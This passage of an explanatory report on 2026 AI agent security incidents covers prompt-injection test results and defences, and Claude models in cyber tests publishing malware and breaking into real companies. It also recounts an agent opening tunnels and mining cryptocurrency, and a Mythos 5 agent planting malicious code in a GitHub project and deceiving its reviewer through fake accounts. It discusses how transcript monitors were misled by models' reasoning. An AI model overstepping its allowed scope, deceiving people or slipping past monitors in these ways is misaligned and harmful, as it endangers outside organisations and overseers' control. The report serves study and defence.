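| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

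The totals are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in practice, because they depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. The researchers also chose their ten ways of presenting hidden instructions from 77 candidates after trial runs, and a different ten could have given quite different rates. The repository row has only four cases per model. The comparisons between models and between channels are more informative than the totals.

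Group chat was the worst channel because of how OpenClaw labelled messages. A harness labels each piece of text in the prompt to tell the model what kind it is. OpenClaw labelled the contents of emails and files as tool results, but gave messages from anyone in a group chat the same label as the owner's requests. With the default settings, any member of the group could address the agent. The attackers asked openly for what they wanted, much as Jannali did when Ash forwarded other people's emails to him. All five models complied every time, although the requests were for things like transferring money.

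Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat and two through code repositories. The other was among the 150 cases with instructions in an email, a to-do list or a tutorial. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31 of those 150 attacks succeeded. So the choice of model made a large difference when the harness labelled the text correctly, but no difference when the harness failed to do so.

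### What the layered defence achieved

Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence. The first searches incoming text for patterns typical of prompt injection before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call before the harness executes it and either allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. It applies fixed rules based on the tool, the action requested and any suspicious activity earlier in the session. The researchers added seven rules of their own for sensitive resources on the server, such as the wallet.

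With both layers in place, none of the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, down from 27.2%. To see how often the defence interrupted ordinary work, the researchers ran 123 tasks from PinchBench, a collection of tests for OpenClaw agents. The defence interrupted 1% of the agent's 899 tool calls, sending eight for review and blocking one.

This is a good result for a fairly simple set of rules, but both numbers overstate how well the defence works. The researchers wrote the rules knowing which attacks they would face, and they do not claim that the defence gives general protection. They tested it with only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped if the defence sent it to a person for review, but the bug reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that many people would approve it without looking.

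The low interruption rate has a similar weakness. Most PinchBench tasks don't involve the resources that the added rules protect, so the defence had few reasons to interrupt. It would interrupt an agent that managed somebody's money more often. The 1% is also a share of tool calls, and a single interruption can hold up a whole task. If the nine interruptions fell in nine different tasks, they affected about 7% of the tasks. The researchers don't report how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence, which would show most directly how much the defence hinders it.

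### How the system prompt changes resistance to phishing

The person who sets up an agent also affects its security through the system prompt, the standing instructions that describe its role. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested this with phishing, which tries to deceive the reader rather than give a model hidden instructions. The test used 2,000 emails written by a language model, half of them phishing emails with real malicious links and half legitimate. Eleven models decided whether to go ahead with the links in each email or block them, under ten different system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions.

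The number of phishing emails that got through depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, let through fewer than 1% when the prompt put security first, and 97% when the prompt described an efficient assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays. Averaged over all the models, 7% got through with the security prompt and 55% with the efficiency prompt. Nora might write something close to the efficiency prompt if she wanted help with a full inbox, with no intention of weakening the agent.

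The security prompt was hardly usable, however, because it led the models to block 57% of the legitimate emails. Litvak got better results with a specific instruction, which told the models to check whether the sender's web domain matched the link's domain. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

That success depended on the test data. The two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, but in real mail they often differ. A colleague who shares an online document, for example, usually links to another company's site. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72. Attackers can also arrange for the domains to match. On the 73 phishing emails where they did, the model's detection rate fell to 30.1%. In 98% of the longer answers that let such an email through, the models' reasoning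 was consistent with the rule, so the error was in the rule itself.

Litvak then told the models that they could block an email with matching domains if something else looked suspicious. This raised GPT-4o-mini's catch rate on those 73 emails to 76.7%, and it blocked 8.2% of the legitimate ones. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly all of the 73 but blocked more than half of the legitimate emails. A company that changes its model therefore has to test its prompt again.

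Litvak also warns that narrow instructions can make a capable model worse, since Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of the phishing emails under the general prompts and only 75.4% under the domain rule. But in his tests the domain rule also cut the share of legitimate emails Haiku blocked from 81% to less than 3%, a tradeoff most people would accept.

The study is a limited guide to current agents. Litvak left out the most capable models because he thought them too slow and expensive for sorting email, and the models he tested only gave verdicts and never acted on them. But one of his results should hold for stronger models too. He retested three models on the ten phishing emails that had been hardest to detect, and each let through at least seven. The models guessed from how the domain name sounded because they could not look up when the domain was registered or whether the recipient knew the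 sender. A stronger model would still need to get that information from another source.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

The LivePI results give some support to the view that prompt injection will fade as models improve. Attacks succeeded once in 150 cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 times against Gemini, and the two models were in use at the same time. Stronger models have appeared since. Clinton's report that attack success rates at Anthropic keep falling also supports this view.

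David C, Gruss and Willison take the opposing view, that no model can reliably separate data from instructions. Willison writes that a product that stops 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces all four attacks to a shared flaw in how agents separate data from instructions.

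The LivePI results support only a weaker form of that claim, that models can't distinguish tool results from user instructions reliably enough. Models followed instructions in text labelled as a tool result far less often than instructions labelled as coming from the user. This suggests that they make some use of the distinction, although the group chat attacks also used different wording, so the comparison isn't clean. Even the most resistant model followed the instructions in one of the 50 emails. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it to every user of that agent, so a low average success rate across many different attacks offers less protection than it seems to.

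A better model also can't make up for information that the harness has discarded. In the group chats, the label didn't show that a message came from someone other than the owner. The remedy is to fix the label or, as with the impostor on Discord, to have the harness check who is asking. Information-flow control goes further by tracking where data came from and limiting where it may go.

Nora would benefit from a more resistant model because it will stop many attacks, but she would still need to follow David C's advice and limit what the agent can do when one succeeds.

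## Claude models on the open internet during security tests

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. No outsider had prompted them to, unlike in the attacks on Copilot and OpenClaw, where an outsider misled the agent. Anthropic had told the models to attack a fictional target as a test, and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access.

### The exercises and the open connection

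In a capture-the-flag exercise, participants have to find a piece of secret information, the flag, by breaking into a computer the organisers prepared. Security professionals practise this way, and AI companies use the exercises to measure how well a new model can attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, and may use any method it can find.

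Irregular, an outside company, built all four tests. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic did not specify in any of the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, because the company wanted to measure what they could do. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

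The danger came from what the model could reach through the open internet connection, though a test like this can look harmless because nothing inside it is real. In a blog post, Willison (2026) called testing models' ability to carry out attacks "a spectacularly risky business".

Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI reported one of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own tests. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs and published them on 30 July. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose models hacked other organisations. Google confirmed a similar case in September, according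 to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The first review had missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January that was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model read the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no other case as serious.

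By the time of the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In a letter to the company on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident took longer to come to light, about seven months.

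### How Mythos 5 came to publish malware

In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. About 30 actions into a run of 1,881, it found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet. It also found the company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. If the model published a package under that name, the company's simulated machines would install it and run its code. Anthropic considers it plausible, but isn't sure, that the test's designers intended this solution.

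The model needed a PyPI account to publish a package. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but got no money either way. It eventually found a free email service it could use and created the account with that address. It published the package about 1,400 actions into the run.

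Fifteen real systems installed the package, and installing it ran the code inside. One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked its access credentials during the installation. The model used those credentials to enter the company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but the model was still preparing another one when the session timed out.

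Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. Few other people would have had a reason to install a package named in a fictional company's instructions, which probably limited the harm. The leak also shows that a sandbox can't protect a working credential left inside it.

Shlegeris's agent had all the permissions it used as soon as it logged in to his desktop, but Mythos 5 had to acquire most of what it used, including an email address, a registry account and another company's credentials. Egress control would have blocked the connection the model needed to open the email account. Tighter permissions on its own machine would not have prevented that step, because anyone on the internet can open an email account.

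The model nearly stopped before publishing anything. It noticed that PyPI's registration page had protection against bots and remarked that this looked like the real internet. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for its secure connections and partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The organisations and the date were both real. A model's training data ends before its release, so the current date can seem to it to be in the future. When security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

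### How three other models responded to real targets

The other incidents began when a model could not reach its target or find the flag there.

| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it took the real systems for | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on its target | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
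| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Other competitors' targets in a simulated internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had broken its target and couldn't abort the task | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, broke into its web application, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because it could reach the site from the exercise and the names matched. Three other runs of the same test led to attacks on the same company. In July, Anthropic considered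 this the most serious impact of the incidents it had found.

The internal research model, which Anthropic has not released and considers about as capable as Mythos 5, was more careful at first. When its target disappeared, it ran a long series of checks on whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then scanned for other machines, attacked several and gained access to one, where it downloaded files. When it recognised a real company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

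In July, Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. In September, it reported restarting that model many times from the moment of recognition and letting it take up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original outcome looks lucky, which makes it a much weaker sign.

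The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target another machine's network address, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried to abort seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

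Anthropic is less concerned about this model than about the others because it tried to stop. It still attacked strangers and hardly ever considered that it might be doing so, but a working abort command could have ended the run before it attacked anyone. A test with the internal research model supports this. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a task without penalty once it had become impossible, then restarted it from the point where its target went down. The model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns.

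### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In July it called the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their makers and users want. It had told the models there was no internet, and it considered their belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

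Anthropic now saw two failings in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The open connection had still made the incidents possible, but Anthropic no longer thought it explained the models' behaviour.

One piece of evidence for bias comes from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not discussed whether the rest were real.

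This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, and they did not have Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its operator has some reason to interpret an ambiguous sign the way the operator's instructions suggest.

Resampling avoids much of this problem. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, keeping the original prompt and changing only some of the evidence. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted only because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, it should have become more cautious when it began to doubt this.

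The model did respond to plainer evidence. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have needed near certainty that its actions were harmful before it would stop. An agent planning to publish malware should stop unless it is nearly certain that doing so is harmless.

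Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. That share dropped to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. When the model admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

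This evidence doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was knowingly deceiving anyone. Anthropic looked for further evidence with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because such tools can produce text that doesn't match the model's internal activity.

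Opus 4.7, by contrast, already believed that its target was real, and it acted against the company in about two thirds of reruns whether or not it was given further evidence that the target was real. When Anthropic added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read without changing anything. A direct message from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero. When questioned, the model initially answered in 75% of cases that it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's production system, it always conceded that nobody had.

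Each rerun starts partway through an attack the model has already begun, which may make the model more likely to continue. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the results of the tool calls, and language models graded most of the answers. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it had little commercial reason to replace a mild explanation with a harsher one.

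Opus 4.7's attack is a clear case of overreach. Mythos 5's case is harder to classify because the model was wrong about its surroundings. But the resampling suggests that correcting the error would often not have changed its behaviour, so overreach is the better description there too.

### How quickly a reminder loses its effect

In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Its later experiments only partly support this. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a message that limited the task to the systems named in the message. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the message. It never stopped without the message.

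Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An instruction at the start of the session might have worked better than the experiment suggests, because the model would have read it before committing to a plan. But the model would also have had to keep following it for more than a thousand actions. The instruction in the experiment was still in the prompt, only a few turns back, and the model often ignored it anyway. In some of Zhong and colleagues' bug reports, by contrast, harnesses had removed the instructions.

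A harness could repeat the limits before every sensitive action, but one rerun in ten continued even when the limits were repeated. A firm limit on which systems an agent can reach has to be enforced in the network, where it doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

### Whether newer models would do the same

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to see how other models would behave. The simulation could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and another model, acting as an auditor, ran it and tried to provoke misconduct. Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time, respectively.

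The rates are hard to apply to real use. They are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the auditor was searching for bad behavior, and nobody knows how often an agent in normal work meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The two newer models also caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. A model that behaves badly in a simulation might behave well on a real network if it could reliably tell them apart, but Mythos 5 either could not or did not try hard enough.

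The results also don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next. Opus 4.7 scored 22%, lower than both newer models, yet it had attacked a real company in four runs. A low score in this simulation therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to leave connected to the open internet.

Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but another of its experiments gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic singles out Mythos 5 as the worst of its models, but its chart shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. A task that can't be completed inside the sandbox seems to be enough to make some models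 test its limits, even if the task has nothing to do with security.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5. It did find training episodes in which a flaw in the task blocked the intended solution, and the model guessed passwords or invented data, justifying this by noting that the website was simulated. These episodes made up about 0.025% of the total and became rarer as training went on. Since much of a model's training takes place in simulations, it may also learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

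Anthropic also says it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 without early versions of some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It tried one version of the model with these tasks and one without. It released the one without them, which staff found much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model.

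But that scale doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did so badly in the simulated exercise. Several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions far less often. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or better at finding harmful routes that the older models missed. Anthropic's measurements don't separate these explanations.

### Which safeguards would have worked

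The simplest safeguard was to cut the test machines off from the internet, which everyone thought had been done. It would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic writes that it and Irregular should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and that live monitoring of the runs would have exposed the problem sooner.

Anthropic also ran the transcripts of the three incidents from July through several of its other safeguards to see what they would have done.

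| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for cyberattacks in public models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Caught, because the model had described the harm |

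The filters would have stopped all three runs almost at once, because the instructions described an attack. When Anthropic tested the filters on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns. This is good evidence that a user of the public products would find it hard to repeat the incidents. The filters don't make the tests themselves safer, since a filter that blocks every attack would also block the exercise.

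In auto mode, a classifier checks each action that the user has not already allowed and denies those it classifies as dangerous. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the classifier also denied. After three denials in a row, auto mode prompts the user, so Anthropic thinks the attack was very unlikely to continue without the user's knowledge. That depends on users reading the prompt, and many don't. The internal research model's attack looked so much like a normal exercise that auto mode let most of it through.

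The monitor that missed Mythos 5's actions is a language model that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It read the model's reasoning along with its actions, and it treated the activity as permitted because Mythos 5 had repeatedly and mistakenly stated that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about half of the actions. As far as Anthropic can tell, Mythos 5 had not been trying to fool a monitor.

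Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve this. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or their results, and caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. It would be safer to check the actions both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either check raises an alarm, although this would still only report what had already happened.

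Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that they catch these behaviours reliably. The designers of both these monitors and Bagmar and Saraf's checking program knew which failures to look for.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions so that other researchers can check its reading of the most troubling case. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. It has also signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to independently investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which models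 were involved, under what conditions they misbehaved and which safeguards were active.

The agreement announced in September was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. In late November, METR's list of publications, which may be incomplete, still contained no report on the incidents. It did include a review of how Anthropic's August risk report treats misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based the review solely on that report and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, so it cannot replace an investigation of the incidents.

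Casar's letter asked whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outgoing network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. A connection to PyPI from a machine that was supposed to have no internet access would have been suspicious whatever the model believed about it. Anthropic had written in July that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that logs existed. Its September assessment analyses the models in great detail but does not answer these questions.

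## Two incidents found by network monitoring: ROME and the UK cyber tests

In two other cases, unexpected network traffic did expose what agents were doing. A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training one of the agents, and the British government was testing the others. Both kept records of their agents' actions, but the first warning came from general security monitoring, which checks a network for any unusual traffic.

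### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model for programming and other long tasks. Its developers trained it partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes, where it worked as an agent with tools. The developers' system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, far more than anyone could watch.

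Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach other parts of the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by an intruder or a faulty limit on outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

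The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a machine outside the network. Firewalls usually block incoming connections, but a reverse tunnel is opened from inside the network, and the outside machine can then use it to get in. The agent had also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team was paying to use for training models.

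According to the developers, none of the task instructions called for a tunnel or mining, and the agent needed neither to complete its work. In the earlier cases, the agents were trying to complete a task. The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume to fix a credentials problem, and Mythos 5 published its package to find a flag. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't help an agent pass a programming test, so it is hard to describe as overreach in pursuit of a task.

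### What the ROME paper leaves open

The developers describe the incident in only a few paragraphs, with no logs and no count of the episodes. They call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the agent took these steps because they served its goal. The mining is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If a program scores code by running tests on it, a mining program running alongside doesn't change the score, and the developers don't explain how mining or a tunnel could have raised it.

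Another possible explanation is that the agent ran somebody else's malicious code. The developers drew programming tasks from more than 20,000 public repositories, and a malicious package can start mining as soon as an agent installs it. They write that the agent was "proactively initiating" the relevant tool calls, which counts against this explanation. But the agent would also have initiated a tool call if it had installed a package containing hidden mining code. The developers don't disclose who controlled the outside machine or which account was to receive the mined cryptocurrency, though this information would help test the explanation.

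It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the account refers only to "the agent". Its mentions of reinforcement learning suggest it was a version of ROME, but the team also used other models, including Claude, to generate training examples.

Elsewhere in the paper, the developers write that their system restricts each sandbox's network access and enforces rules on outgoing traffic. Those rules should have blocked a tunnel to an unknown machine. The agent may have found a way around the rules, the rules may have been too loose, or the developers may have added them after the incident, and each of these would need a different fix.

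The developers had little reason to invent an incident that makes their own security look bad, so their account is fairly good evidence that the agent's sessions produced the traffic. It is weak evidence of why this happened.

ROME's developers responded by changing the training data. They sorted the problems they found in their logs into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They then built ordinary-looking tasks with hidden traps, such as a code-editing job that subtly steers the agent towards changing protected system files. For each task they produced a model solution that avoided the trap, which they used in later training. They give no figures on whether the violations became rarer, and they mention no change to the network limits in their account of the incident.

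### A British test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. In late July 2026 it was running seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range was already in use and the other was new. As in Anthropic's tests, the agents had to break in and find a flag.

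Unlike Anthropic, which had connected its models to the internet by mistake, AISI did so on purpose so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026), which supplied one of the models, says that the prompt listed the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits. The prompt contained no rules for using the internet.

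AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the test's scope) in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious PyPI package, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the remaining 44 runs, which tested five other models.

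### The attempt to plant malicious code

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of this run from AISI's technical report.

The agent searched GitHub for keywords related to the exercise and found a project that it wrongly connected with its target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* attributes the error partly to the developer's email address, which used a domain that the agent had also seen in the test network's DNS cache, a list of internet names that machines have recently looked up. The domain belonged to the developer's email provider, so the match gave almost no information about the developer. The agent still concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the range.

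The agent created a GitHub account and submitted a pull request that looked like a small bug fix but contained code for installing malware. It also hid instructions for the developer's own coding agent in a bug report. It used invented identities to email two developers, and some of the emails included malicious downloads. According to SC Media, these were meant to obtain GitHub credentials, which the agent could have used to approve its own pull request.

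Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied it, then edited the code and claimed the suspicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. AISI writes that the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the edit replaced the malicious code with a new variant.

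The agent then created a second account and used it to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the second would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent used the first account to thank the second for its verification.

Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent and the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The agent briefly had access to his sandbox while he did so. The maintainer then rejected the code and closed the pull request.

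AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The developer in this case also had some luck, because a stranger read the code closely and, when two apparent users contradicted him, tested it instead of giving way.

It is hard to believe that the AISI incident was a stunt to show off a developer's new model, although Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected this of the recent incidents. AISI has no model to sell, the argument took place on a public website, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. The ROME incident has no comparable outside witnesses.

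### What agents left for later agents

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, which later agents found and used.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. It found a GitHub token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, and used it to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub for updates. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code intended for software on the range. The setup failed, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

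AISI had put the agents in virtual machines, which isolated them from its other systems. No agent tried to break out or attack those systems. But the virtual machines could not keep the runs separate, because any agent with internet access can leave text on a public website for another to read.

If one agent picks up accounts and plans from another, the runs are not independent, and one bad run can lead to several more. In that case, nine out-of-bounds runs out of 43 don't show that Mythos 5 goes out of bounds about a fifth of the time. AISI writes that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

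### AISI's explanations

AISI believes the agents did all this to complete their task. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, but they started to do so as they kept looking for a way in.

In some runs, a setup mistake gave agents on the newer, harder range the prompt for the older one. This made the task harder and led them to believe they could not solve it without going beyond its intended scope. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that models are more likely to overstep when a task seems impossible. But AISI found that some agents overstepped even with the right prompt, so the mistake was at most part of the cause.

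AISI also blames its own decisions about internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concludes from the prompt that the models broke no rules but found loopholes, like a genie granting a wish too literally. He is right that the prompt set no rules for using the internet, but it did identify the networks the agents were supposed to attack, and a stranger's software project was not among them. A human tester would hardly have read the same prompt as permission to send malware to a hobby programmer.

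Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI combined an open connection with disabled filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why one model took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI found nothing similar from five of the seven models, but those five averaged fewer than nine runs each, too few to rule out similar actions.

### Whether better information would have stopped the agent

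iTnews quotes the agent as reasoning during the incident that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much its mistaken belief mattered. They work at AISI and had access to the complete transcripts.

They restarted Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, with another program simulating the internet. The model started from a summary of the session so far, like those harnesses use to shorten long sessions. The original summary had described real people with words such as "persona", so it presented the model's guess about the developer back to the model as an established fact.

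The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

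These results partly support Schneier. A clear prohibition worked much better than giving the model facts that should have led it to the same conclusion, so a better prompt might well have prevented most of the harm. But a few runs continued even after the researchers had closed the loophole, so the loophole was not the only problem.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's instruction file for Claude as a sign that the project was staged, although many human developers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning".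 It is much like the biased reasoning that Anthropic described after its own incidents.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the problem was specific to this incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

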